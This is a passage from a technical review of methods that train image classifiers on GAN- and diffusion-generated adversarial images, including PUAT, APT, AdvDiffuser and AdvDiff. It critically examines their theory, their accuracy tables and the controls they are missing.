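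## A method that claims to remove the trade-off

Poursaeed and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from a finished GAN. In *Provable Unrestricted Adversarial Training without Compromise with Generalizability* (PUAT), Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) train the generator and the classifier together, along with a small network that does the attacking. They claim that this removes the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. PUAT had higher clean accuracy than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, even though it learned from unlabelled pictures that ordinary training never used.

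### Four networks trained together

PUAT's generator $G$ takes random numbers $z$ and a label $y$ and draws a picture $G(z, y)$. The attacker $A$ takes the same $z$ and $y$ and returns altered numbers $z_a$, from which the generator draws a second picture, $\tilde{x} = G(z_a, y)$. Training rewards the attacker when the classifier $C$ mislabels that second picture. Song and colleagues needed up to 500 gradient steps to find one adversarial picture, whereas a trained attacker network produces $z_a$ in a single pass.

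The discriminator $D$ judges pairs of a picture and a label. It should accept real labelled pictures. It should reject the generator's pictures with their requested labels, and unlabelled real pictures with labels guessed by the classifier. It should therefore reject a convincing picture of a horse labelled "truck".

This arrangement extends the design in *Triple Generative Adversarial Nets* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2017) for semi-supervised learning, which uses a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. Earlier GANs for this purpose used one network both to detect fakes and to assign labels. Li and colleagues argued that these tasks conflict. If the generator produces a perfect picture of a horse, a good classifier should confidently label it a horse, but a good detector should still give some probability to its being fake. They used a separate network for each task, and PUAT adds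 the attacker.

The four networks share one objective:

$$\min_{C,\,G}\;\max_{A,\,D}\;\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big].$$

The first term scores the discriminator's judgements:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}\log D(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1 - D(G(z,y), y)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\log\big(1 - D(x, C(x))\big).$$

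$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$ is the classifier's ordinary loss on real labelled pictures, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is its loss on the adversarial pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial loss. The attacker is trained only on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ and the generator only on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$. The generator therefore gets no reward for fooling the classifier, which should keep its pictures realistic and in the requested class. The attacker can still exploit the generator's mistakes, because a picture generated as a "5" that looks like a 6 also has a high loss.

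Lilin Zhang and colleagues revised the paper in May 2024. The revised method also trains the classifier on norm-bounded adversarial images, so its robustness to pixel attacks does not come from generated images alone.

### Separate distributions or too little data

According to Lilin Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because adversarial and natural images follow separate distributions. A classifier trained on both learns a mixture and so fits neither distribution as well as it could. If the adversarial images came from the same distribution as the natural ones, the classifier would have only one distribution to learn and the trade-off would disappear. Stutz and colleagues had made a similar argument about small changes to existing images. PUAT extends it to new images by treating each as a slightly altered version of a natural image that is not in the dataset.

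Lilin Zhang and colleagues also treat norm-bounded adversarial images as a special case of unrestricted ones, so training on unrestricted images should protect against both. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, under which an unrestricted adversarial example comes from the natural distribution of its class, because Stutz and colleagues found that norm-bounded attacks move images almost straight off the natural manifold.

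A rival explanation is that robust classifiers need more data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) studies a curve-fitting problem in which the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrinks as the number of training points grows. The extra points don't need human labels. In robust self-training (RST), developers train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures, use it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones, and then run adversarial training on both sets. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows that, in a two-class model, the guessed labels help as long as more than half of them are right and there is enough unlabelled data.

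*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that RST eliminates the trade-off in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, RST had lower clean and robust error than plain adversarial training for every number of labelled images tested. This result is weaker than the theorem because it compares RST with adversarial training, not ordinary training. Wang and colleagues mention another explanation for the trade-off, that adversarial examples in training are often too strong. This has led some researchers to use fewer attack steps or smaller changes.

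Under both the distribution account and the data account, a method with access to unlabelled pictures should do better. A gain from PUAT can therefore distinguish between the two accounts only if the comparison method has access to the same pictures.

### What the theorems prove

The theory describes the networks as probability distributions over pairs of pictures and labels. Let $P$ be the real distribution, $P_G$ the generator's, and $P_C$ the distribution of real pictures paired with the classifier's labels. The first result is that the GAN part of the objective is optimal when $P = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_G + P_C)$.

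This allows the generator and the classifier to be wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the animal in a blurry picture is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. The classifier could give "cat" a probability of 30% if 70% of the generator's pictures of such animals were labelled "cat". Li and colleagues had found the same problem in their own method and fixed it by adding $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$, which is lowest only when $P_C = P$. The generator's distribution must then also equal $P$.

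Under PUAT's main theorem, the adversarial loss is also lowest at $P_C = P_G = P$. The same classifier is then best on both clean and adversarial pictures, so there is no trade-off. The proof requires networks flexible enough to represent the real distribution, training that finds the optimum and, most importantly, a generator that matches the real distribution exactly. One step is also approximate, because it minimises an upper bound on the difference between $P_G$ and $P_C$ instead of the difference itself.

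If all of this holds, the conclusion follows almost directly from PUAT's definition of an unrestricted adversarial example as a natural picture that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that labels every natural picture correctly has no such examples. The theorem does not cover classifiers that mislabel some natural pictures, and developers need to know what happens to those.

Matching the real distribution doesn't protect against norm-bounded attacks either. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier that calculates the exact probability of each class fits the real distribution perfectly, yet small shifts in the weak features still make it misclassify almost every time.

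A further result concerns finite data. It bounds the total variation distance between $P$ and the average of $P_G$ and $P_C$, a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With $m$ labelled and $n$ unlabelled pictures, the distance is at most

$$B = \sqrt{\frac{b}{2} + \frac{\hat{\mathcal{L}}}{4} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{8m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{32n}}}$$

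with probability at least $(1-\delta)^2$. Here $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ is the best score that a discriminator can achieve on the training data, and $b$ is 1 plus the largest value of $\log(P/P_{GC})$, where $P_{GC}$ is the average of $P_G$ and $P_C$. That logarithm is zero when the distributions match and its largest value is positive otherwise, so $b$ is at least 1 and $B$ is at least $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71.

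Even with unlimited data and a perfect generator, the bound therefore allows the distributions to be far apart. Lilin Zhang and colleagues use this part of the theory to argue that more labelled data makes the distributions match more closely and so improves the trade-off. But with 4,000 labelled pictures, 46,000 unlabelled ones and $\delta = 0.05$, the two data terms raise the bound only from 0.707 to 0.715. The bound therefore gives little reason to expect more labels to help, though they may well do so in practice.

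### The results

One of the rival methods is TRADES, the combination of clean loss and attack penalty that Lin and colleagues also tried. In the formula that *SORA* (2026) gives, with the weight written as $\beta$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} KL\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the classifier's list of label probabilities. A larger $\beta$ favours robustness. Lilin Zhang and colleagues set it to 5 on most datasets and to 1 on CIFAR-100.

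In the revised paper, PUAT had a clean accuracy of 83.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.2% for ordinary training and 55.3% for TRADES. Its accuracy against an attack in the style of Song and colleagues was 92.6%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet32 (ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels), clean accuracy was 51.2% for PUAT and 53.1% for ordinary training. That difference could be chance if the test set was small, since ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class.

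The CIFAR-100 result is clearer. The table includes RST and adversarial training with extra pictures from a diffusion model. The paper calls the diffusion method DMAT, but it is unrelated to Lin and colleagues' dual manifold adversarial training. The GPGD attack starts from a new GAN picture and uses gradient steps to make it adversarial.

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack | GPGD | Song-style attack |
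|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.02% | 0.02% | 0.00% | 10.59% | 26.59% |
| TRADES | 34.23% | 14.40% | 11.99% | 8.43% | 24.56% |
| Adversarial, with diffusion-made pictures | 30.81% | 5.88% | 2.68% | 10.88% | 31.81% |
| RST | 50.34% | 17.36% | 13.36% | 16.26% | 41.82% |
| PUAT | 51.95% | 18.45% | 17.16% | 16.21% | 38.32% |

PUAT had the highest clean accuracy of the four robust methods, but was seven points below ordinary training. The reported spread between runs was about half a point, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. On generated attacks, PUAT did no better than RST, which trains on norm-bounded images and uses no generator. The two were level under GPGD, and RST was 3.5 points ahead under the Song-style attack.

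In PUAT's theory, the trade-off depends on how well the generator matches real pictures, so CIFAR-100 should be difficult. It has 500 training pictures per class, most of them unlabelled in these experiments, compared with 5,000 per class in CIFAR-10. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it also means that PUAT lowers clean accuracy when the generator is not good enough, and real applications often have more than a hundred classes.

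### The effect of unlabelled pictures

Ordinary training used only the labelled pictures. In the first version of the paper, there were 4,000 of these for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for the SVHN house numbers, while PUAT and RST also had 46,000 unlabelled pictures for CIFAR-10 and 72,257 for SVHN. That version included, as a control, a variant of PUAT that used only labelled pictures.

| Training (first version) | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, Song-style attack | SVHN, clean | SVHN, Song-style attack |
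|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.52% | 44.83% | 86.12% | 80.42% |
| TRADES | 65.59% | 37.14% | 80.86% | 62.79% |
| RST | 73.89% | 56.42% | 87.59% | 79.19% |
| PUAT, labelled pictures only | 76.96% | 63.83% | 87.64% | 88.14% |
| PUAT | 83.47% | 81.65% | 90.35% | 95.52% |

PUAT originally beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10 by 13 points, and about half of that lead remained without unlabelled pictures. In the revised paper, ordinary training reached 80.2%, nearly ten points more than before, while PUAT stayed at about 83%. The most likely reason is a stronger network or better training settings. The new figure for ordinary training is also higher than the 77.0% that PUAT reached without unlabelled pictures, so PUAT's earlier lead under that condition may have come from a weak baseline rather than from the method itself.

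A fairer comparison is with the triple GAN of Li and colleagues, which uses the unlabelled pictures but has no defence against attacks. They tested it with the same numbers of labels, and its clean accuracy was 83.0% on CIFAR-10 and 94.2% on SVHN. PUAT's clean accuracy in the first version was half a point higher on CIFAR-10 and four points lower on SVHN. The two papers used different training runs and possibly different networks, so small differences mean little. Still, the whole gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 could have come from semi-supervised learning, not from the adversarial pictures.

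Later work on adversarial training with few labels does include this kind of control. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) measures the clean accuracy of FixMatch, a semi-supervised method with no defence, alongside that of the paper's own robust classifiers.

### Attacks that may have been too easy

On CIFAR-10, PUAT labelled 92.6% of the Song-style adversarial pictures correctly but only 83.0% of ordinary ones, even though an attack is supposed to find pictures that are harder than usual. Accuracy was also higher for adversarial pictures on SVHN in the first version (95.5% against 90.4%) and on CIFAR-100 with the network trained on diffusion-made pictures (31.8% against 30.8%). In these cases, the attack probably started from generated pictures that were easier than real ones and did not make them much harder.

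The settings support this suspicion. The revised paper let each number in the code change by only 0.01 before Song and colleagues' penalty applied, which is very little if the codes come from a standard normal distribution. It gave a weight of 100 to both this penalty and the auxiliary classifier's term, which may steer the search towards typical, easy pictures.

Researchers could check this by measuring each network's accuracy on unattacked pictures from the same generator. A score of 93% for PUAT would mean the attack had almost no effect, while 99% would mean it did some damage and would make the 92.6% more informative.

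GPGD has a different problem on SVHN. In the first version, PUAT had 77.4% accuracy when the attacker used PUAT's own gradients, but only 61.4% on pictures built to fool the RST network. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transfer attack, so the 77.4% figure was probably too high. Alternatively, attacks on the RST network may have changed some digits into other digits, since attacks on robust classifiers tend to leave visible traces of the wrong class. PUAT's "errors" on those pictures would then be correct answers, and neither figure would measure robustness properly.

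The norm-bounded attack in the first version was also weak. Its listed cap was 0.0031, a tenth of the usual 8/255, and an ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 25% accuracy under it. The revised paper used standard caps and added AutoAttack, with mixed results for PUAT. On SVHN, with a cap of 8/255, PUAT's robust accuracy was 59.2% under PGD but only 33.4% under AutoAttack. The 26-point drop suggests that PGD missed errors that were there. Two rival methods scored 47.3% and 43.7% under AutoAttack, although the paper's text presents PUAT as more robust. On CIFAR-100, PUAT's accuracy was only 1.3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and its AutoAttack score was the best of the methods compared.

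### Raising the weight on generated adversarial pictures

The strongest evidence for PUAT comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10 in which Lilin Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight on generated adversarial pictures. Every setting used the same unlabelled pictures, so those pictures cannot explain the differences in accuracy. In the first version of the paper, clean accuracy and accuracy under all four attacks rose together as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 1, then levelled off. When they raised the corresponding weight in RST, robust accuracy against pixel attacks rose but clean accuracy fell. In the revised paper, accuracy dropped when PUAT's $\lambda$ became too large, which they attribute to overfitting.

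They also plotted accuracy during training. When they trained without the generated adversarial pictures, clean test accuracy rose and then declined, a sign of overfitting, but with the pictures it rose and stayed level. Robust test accuracy declined late in training in both cases, so they stopped training early, when validation accuracy was best.

These curves suggest that the generated pictures help on CIFAR-10, but not that the attacker is responsible, because setting $\lambda$ to zero in the first version's objective removes all generated pictures from the classifier's supervised training. Li and colleagues had already found that a classifier improved when trained on unattacked pictures from the generator. PUAT needed a comparison with unattacked pictures at the same weight, much like the random-mixing control of Gowal and colleagues.

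Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack can also rise together in methods that do not remove the trade-off. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied how often a classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. More clean training raised a small network's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% and its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 43.5% to 44.9%. In a larger network, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy under attack from 48.3% to 46.6%.

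To support their claim that PUAT brings the distributions together, Lilin Zhang and colleagues mapped real pictures, generated pictures and the classifier's decisions. With the full method, the classes formed clean clusters, and the classifier assigned between 165 and 227 pictures to each CIFAR-10 class, compared with a true count of 200. When they removed the adversarial training stage, the clusters blurred and the classifier labelled all 2,000 pictures "automobile". But that stage, as they define it, includes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}$, the ordinary loss on labelled pictures. The theory of Li and colleagues would allow the same collapse in any triple GAN without that loss, so it cannot be attributed to the lack of adversarial pictures.

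## Fine-tuning ImageNet classifiers on generated adversarial images

The experiments described so far used small pictures or a limited number of classes. In *Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning*, Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2022) used all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fine-tuned a classifier on 50,000 generated adversarial images, which raised its accuracy against new attacks of the same kind from 54.0% to 57.5%. They did not report its accuracy on ordinary photographs after fine-tuning.

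Researchers have since used diffusion models to make adversarial images, but the two groups below that trained classifiers on these images used simpler datasets than ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 13 to 34 points on CIFAR-10 and stayed about the same on handwritten digits.

### Adjusting the generator itself

Adversarial Pivotal Tuning (APT) starts from a real photograph. It uses StyleGAN-XL, a version of StyleGAN trained on ImageNet, to generate images of 256 by 256 pixels. It first searches for the latent code and noise that make the generated image look most like the photograph. This search takes 1,000 optimisation steps and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The resulting code, called the pivot, produces only a rough copy of the photograph.

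The second step keeps the code $w$ and noise $n$ fixed and changes the generator's weights $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} \;+\; 0.01\, L\big(\theta, G_\phi(w, n), y'\big) \;+\; 0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} .$$

The first term grows with the distance between the picture and the photograph, measured in pixel values and in visual similarity. It also penalizes changes to the pictures that nearby codes produce. The second term is the classifier's loss for a wrong label $y'$ drawn at random, so lowering it makes the classifier more likely to choose that label. The third term falls as StyleGAN-XL's discriminators rate the picture as more likely to be real. Christensen and colleagues stopped the tuning when the distance from the photograph reached 0.2, because larger limits reduced detail and risked changing the class.

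The changes are often small but meaningful. One praying mantis lost an eye, a racing car became a different type of racing car, and a spaceship lost its lettering.

Lin and colleagues searched over codes and kept the generator's weights fixed. When Christensen and colleagues applied that method to StyleGAN-XL, people labeled only 12.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 90.0% for APT and 95.0% for real photographs. When they instead added pixel noise to the generator's rough copies of photographs, people labeled 42.5% correctly. Pixel noise rarely hides an object, so many of the copies had probably lost the object before the attack began. Lin and colleagues had an easier task because they used ten broad classes and limited the change to each number in the code to 0.02. Their gains in clean accuracy may therefore be hard to repeat on the full ImageNet unless the generator can reproduce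 its photographs more faithfully.

### How much of the damage came from the attack

Christensen and colleagues attacked two classifiers designed for robustness to natural changes in pictures, not to adversarial attacks. One was a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME, which distorts training pictures in varied ways. The other was FAN-ViT, a vision transformer. They tested the attacks on 3,000 ImageNet validation photographs, three from each class.

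APT lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 54.0% for the PRIME network and from 83.6% to 62.0% for FAN-ViT. If each network still misclassified the photographs it had already got wrong, APT fooled the PRIME network on 30% of the photographs it had classified correctly and FAN-ViT on 26%. The concept-based attack succeeded far more often, but it did not have to stay close to a particular photograph.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from StyleGAN-XL's imperfect copying. Eight other classifiers lost between 12.7 and 22.4 points on the pictures made to fool the PRIME network. On those made to fool FAN-ViT, six of the eight others lost more than FAN-ViT did. Christensen and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack transfers between classifiers, but it could equally mean that the generated pictures are harder for any classifier. They do not report the classifiers' accuracy on copies made without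 the attack, which would distinguish the two explanations.

The attack itself did have some effect. The PRIME network's average probability for the correct label fell from 69.7% to 23.4%, while an ordinary ResNet-50's fell only from 68.6% to 48.3% on the same pictures. All seven example pictures fooled the PRIME network, but only one still did when Christensen and colleagues removed the term that rewards errors.

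Most of the generated pictures seem to have kept their original class. Twenty-five people compared 40 of them with their originals, and the majority thought that the class had changed in two. Among the 14 pictures that the classifier assigned to a different class from the original, the majority thought that the class had changed in one. With so few pictures, that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from near zero to about a third.

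### Fine-tuning on 50,000 images

For the training experiment, Christensen and colleagues applied APT to 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set, about 4% of the total, using the PRIME network as the victim. They then fine-tuned that network on the resulting images with a learning rate of 0.001. They do not say how many passes they made through the images or whether they kept any layers fixed.

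The training set apparently included images that did not fool the network. If accuracy fell by the same 23 points as on the validation photographs, the attack caused new errors on fewer than 12,000 of the 50,000 images. The rest were StyleGAN-XL's versions of photographs that the network still labelled correctly or had mislabelled before the attack.

They tested the fine-tuned network properly, by running APT again with that network as the victim. Its accuracy on the new pictures was 57.5%, up from 54.0%. (The gain is given as 3.7 points in their text but 3.5 in their table.) With 3,000 pictures, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.9 points, so the gain is probably real. But it recovers only 15% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The average probability for the correct label recovered more, from 23.4% to 42.0%.

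Christensen and colleagues also tested the network on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Average accuracy barely changed, from 54.5% to 54.4%, because gains on some corruptions offset losses on others. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points on fog and 3.3 on zoom blur, and fell by 4.2 on pixelation and 3.8 on JPEG compression. They suggest that APT's changes do not include noise or digital distortions, so the network did not learn to handle them. That would explain why accuracy did not improve on these corruptions, but not why it fell on some of them.

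ImageNet-C also gives indirect evidence about clean accuracy. Brightness changes are the mildest corruption for this network, and its accuracy on them fell from 71.5% to 71.2% after fine-tuning. A large loss on ordinary photographs would probably have lowered that figure more.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) also suggests that light fine-tuning need not reduce clean accuracy much. Networks fine-tuned on blurred or noisy photographs kept almost the same accuracy on uncorrupted ImageNet. Their accuracy on corrupted images improved only for the kind of corruption they had seen. Blur is a much simpler change than the ones APT makes, so this result supports only a guess that the PRIME network kept its clean accuracy. That accuracy was not measured, though measuring it would have taken one more run over the validation photographs.

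### AdvDiffuser and a large loss on CIFAR-10

GANs struggle with datasets as varied as ImageNet, which is one reason attackers turned to diffusion models. After each denoising step, *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) takes one or more PGD steps on the partly denoised image to raise the classifier's loss. The permitted change is smaller than the noise the diffusion model handles at that step, and later denoising removes the most conspicuous traces of the attack.

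The method can start from pure noise or from an existing photograph. With a photograph, it estimates which regions the classifier uses to recognise the object, keeps those regions close to the original, and makes larger changes elsewhere. *ScoreAdv* (2025), a later attack, likewise alternates denoising with adjustments based on the classifier's gradient and blends in a reference picture.

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers on images they generated during training, but only on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy for three of these networks and for a public network adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. Ordinary training gave 94.7% accuracy on clean images.

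| Test | $\ell_2$ training | Images from photographs | Images from noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.2% | 81.8% | 61.2% | 67.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 33.4% | 8.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| $\ell_2$, size 1 | 38.6% | 7.8% | 25.4% | 13.6% |
| JPEG | 6.4% | 3.0% | 17.6% | 8.6% |
| Recolouring | 38.0% | 39.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Perceptual | 0.0% | 35.6% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| Spatial | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

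The networks trained on AdvDiffuser images lost 12.9, 33.5 and 27.7 points of clean accuracy. On the last four attacks, none of which closely resembles those used in $\ell_2$ training, their average accuracy was between 19% and 22%, compared with 11% for the $\ell_2$ network. Most of that advantage comes from the perceptual attack. The table does not include accuracy against AdvDiffuser itself, so the networks' robustness to the attack that produced their training images is unknown.

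Chen and colleagues emphasise the gain in robustness but do not discuss the loss of clean accuracy, which is much larger than any caused by StyleGAN or AC-GAN images. Sharper images evidently do not guarantee a smaller loss. One plausible cause is that the PGD steps leave unnatural patterns in the images. Under the intrinsic-dimension account of Altinisik and colleagues, training on such off-manifold images should lower clean accuracy and add some robustness to pixel attacks. The network trained on images from noise fits this prediction, with the lowest clean accuracy of the three and the best results against both pixel attacks.

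*AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) provides independent evidence of such patterns in AdvDiffuser's pictures, although it proposes a rival attack. It measured how far generated ImageNet pictures were from real ones with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a standard network extracts from each set and is lower when the sets are more alike. Unattacked pictures from its diffusion model scored 12.3, pictures from its own attack scored 16.2, and pictures from its reimplementation of AdvDiffuser scored 26.8.

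Wrong labels are another possible cause, especially for pictures made from noise. On a picture 32 pixels wide, a few changes may be enough to turn a cat into a dog. The amount of real pictures in each batch would also matter, since networks trained mostly on generated pictures tend to do worse on real ones.

### AdvDiff and a small test on digits

Dai and colleagues replaced the PGD steps with a gentler push. After each denoising step, AdvDiff moves the picture $x_{t-1}$ a little towards a chosen wrong label $y_{\text{tar}}$:

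$$x^{*}_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, \nabla \log f(y_{\text{tar}} \mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise at that step and $s$ sets the strength. It is the same kind of push that the concept-based attack uses. AdvDiff can also repeat the whole process several times. Each time, it adjusts the starting noise according to how the classifier labelled the last finished picture.

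AdvDiff succeeded in 99.8% of attempts against an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 and in 92.4% against an adversarially trained one. However, the training experiment in Dai, Liang and Xiao's *Supplementary Materials for AdvDiff* used a ResNet-18 for MNIST digits, not an ImageNet classifier. The training used 1,000 AdvDiff images per class.

| Training on MNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AdvDiff |
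|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| AdvDiff images | 99.2% | 16.8% | 32.6% |
| PGD images | 95.2% | 79.2% | 13.5% |

Training on AdvDiff images did not lower clean accuracy. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points, but this is 20 of the 10,000 test digits and could be chance. The training gave limited protection, since the network still mislabelled two-thirds of AdvDiff's images. PGD training gave strong protection against PGD but little against AdvDiff, as usually happens when the attack changes.

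Dai and colleagues attribute the modest protection to the unlimited supply of starting noise. An attack on existing pictures has to start near one of them, whereas a diffusion model can start from any noise, so a finite training set covers only some of the pictures it could generate. This explanation is reasonable, but a GAN also has an unlimited supply of input codes, and Poursaeed and colleagues reported that training on AC-GAN images raised accuracy on attacked MNIST digits to 84.5%. The two studies may have differed in how many images they used or in which classifier they built the test pictures to fool.

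### Deceptive Diffusion as a proposed source of images

AdvDiffuser and AdvDiff both need the classifier's gradients while generating each image. *Deceptive Diffusion* (Beerens, Higham and Higham, 2024) instead uses the gradients beforehand, to make adversarial images for training the diffusion model. Beerens, Higham and Higham ran an $\ell_2$ PGD attack on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, and it succeeded on 51,918. They trained the diffusion model on those adversarial images, each with its original label. Given the label 3, the model generates a new digit that should look like a 3 but that the classifier should get wrong.

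They generated 100 pictures of each digit, and the classifier gave 93.6% of them a label other than the requested one. When the diffusion model was trained on unattacked digits, the classifier gave 99.5% of its pictures the requested label. Some of the 93.6% could be badly drawn digits, because the count depends only on the classifier's answer. Replacing part of the diffusion model's clean training data with attacked pictures lowered the classifier's accuracy on its output roughly in proportion to the share replaced, so a developer could choose how many of the generated pictures are adversarial.

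Beerens and colleagues suggest using these images for adversarial training, but they did not retrain a classifier. The method's main attraction is speed, because after the initial training, an adversarial image takes no longer to generate than an ordinary one. Its likely weakness as a defence is that the generative model learned from small pixel attacks. Training a classifier on its images might protect against similar pixel patterns but do little against an attack that changes the pose or the background.

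### Fixed sets and regenerated images

A fixed set of adversarial images can stop fooling the classifier as training changes its weights. Developers can avoid this by regenerating the images during training, but each new set requires more computation.

APT used a fixed set of images, built against the PRIME network before fine-tuning. The small gain on new attacks would make sense if much of the learning applied only to those images. Testing the fine-tuned network on APT images built against the original network would show whether this was the case. High accuracy on those and 57.5% on new ones would mean the set had gone out of date, whereas low accuracy on both would mean the network had learned little from the images.

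The AdvDiff supplement describes its training data as a number of images per class, which suggests a fixed set as well. A deceptive diffusion model can generate as many images as a developer wants, but they would be outdated by design because the model learned the errors of one particular classifier. For each digit, the wrong labels its images received correlated closely with those from the original PGD attack (0.79 to 0.98). A developer would have to attack the new classifier and retrain the diffusion model to get up-to-date errors.

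Only AdvDiffuser clearly trained on freshly generated images rather than a stored set. It also had the largest loss of clean accuracy, but this doesn't show that regenerating the images caused the loss, because the studies used different attacks, classifiers and image collections. A direct test would train the same network twice on AdvDiffuser images, once with a stored set and once with fresh ones.

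Computing time is the main obstacle on ImageNet. Dai and colleagues timed three diffusion attacks at 9.2 seconds per picture for AdvDiff, 28.2 for DiffAttack and 38.6 for AdvDiffuser. At these rates, a fixed set as large as APT's would take about 128 hours with AdvDiff or 536 with AdvDiffuser on the same hardware. Making a new AdvDiff picture for every ImageNet training photograph on each of 90 passes would take about 290,000 hours. That is roughly an eighth of the estimate for concept-based images, but still impractical for most developers. APT also requires a lot of computation, since its reconstruction step alone needed 50 million rounds of optimisation for 50,000 photographs.

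One way to generate fewer images is to make new ones only when the old ones stop helping. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, using images that were hard to classify but not adversarial. They trained a classifier on diffusion-generated images until its accuracy on real validation images levelled off. They then generated images that were hard for the current classifier, added them to the existing set and resumed training. In their ImageNet experiments, this took far fewer generated images than making one large set in advance.

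Another option is to choose pictures that stay difficult when the classifier changes. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate objects in unusual settings, textures and materials, such as a bench in a swimming pool. They kept the pictures that several classifiers got wrong and had paid workers check the labels. A ResNet-101 not used in the selection scored 67.7% on ImageNet and 12.6% on the selected pictures. Errors that many networks share should survive a few rounds of fine-tuning better than errors specific to one set of weights. However, the same filter would discard most concept-based images, because they rarely fool other classifiers, and a defence against the concept-based attack needs to cover errors specific to the classifier under attack.

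### The control that these experiments lack

None of these training experiments reports results for a network trained on an equal number of ordinary generated images, so their gains cannot be attributed to the adversarial step. A classifier fine-tuned on 50,000 StyleGAN-XL images may simply adapt to the look of that generator's images, which would raise its accuracy on any of them, including adversarial ones.

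The explanation is especially plausible for APT, because classifiers it had not targeted also did badly on its images. Christensen and colleagues could easily have made a control by processing the same 50,000 photographs with the weight on the classifier's loss set to zero instead of 0.01, then fine-tuning a second copy of the PRIME network on the results. If new attacks fooled both copies equally often, the adversarial step would have contributed nothing. A control for AdvDiff would turn off the adversarial guidance and keep the number of images per class the same.

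The control can help explain losses in accuracy as well as gains. AdvDiffuser's clean accuracy of 61.2% might come from the attack or from the generated pictures. If unattacked pictures from the same diffusion model gave a similar figure, a better generator or more real photographs in each batch might fix the problem. If they gave 90%, the attack would be responsible.

Changes that involve no generated adversarial images can also raise accuracy by a few points. When Huang and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet classifier's features to resemble a diffusion model's, its clean accuracy rose from 74.40% to 76.30% and its accuracy under norm-bounded attack rose from 54.34% to 56.42%. APT's gain of 3.5 points therefore can't be attributed to adversarial images without a control.

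Askari-Hemmat and colleagues came closest to the missing comparison, but they measured accuracy on real photographs, not protection from attacks. They trained classifiers only on generated pictures and found that the choice of pictures mattered. On ImageNet, pictures chosen to be hard for the current classifier gave higher accuracy than 13 million ordinary generated ones, even though there were only a tenth as many.

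They guided the diffusion model towards high entropy, a measure of how undecided the classifier is, whereas an adversarial search looks for high loss. Suppose a picture is meant to show a corgi. If the classifier gives "corgi" and "hamster" 50% each, the entropy is 0.69 and the loss for "corgi" is also 0.69. If it gives "hamster" 99% and "corgi" 1%, the entropy drops to 0.06 but the loss rises to 4.6. Entropy guidance therefore favours the first picture, while an adversarial search favours the second.

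An entropy search therefore collects fewer of the generator's clear mistakes, such as a hamster labelled "corgi", but it also misses the confident errors that are most important for a defence to correct. Hard pictures have worked on ImageNet, which is a reason to try regenerated adversarial images there, with ordinary generated images as the control, but that success doesn't show whether clean accuracy would rise.

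## Robustness to generative attacks that were not used in training

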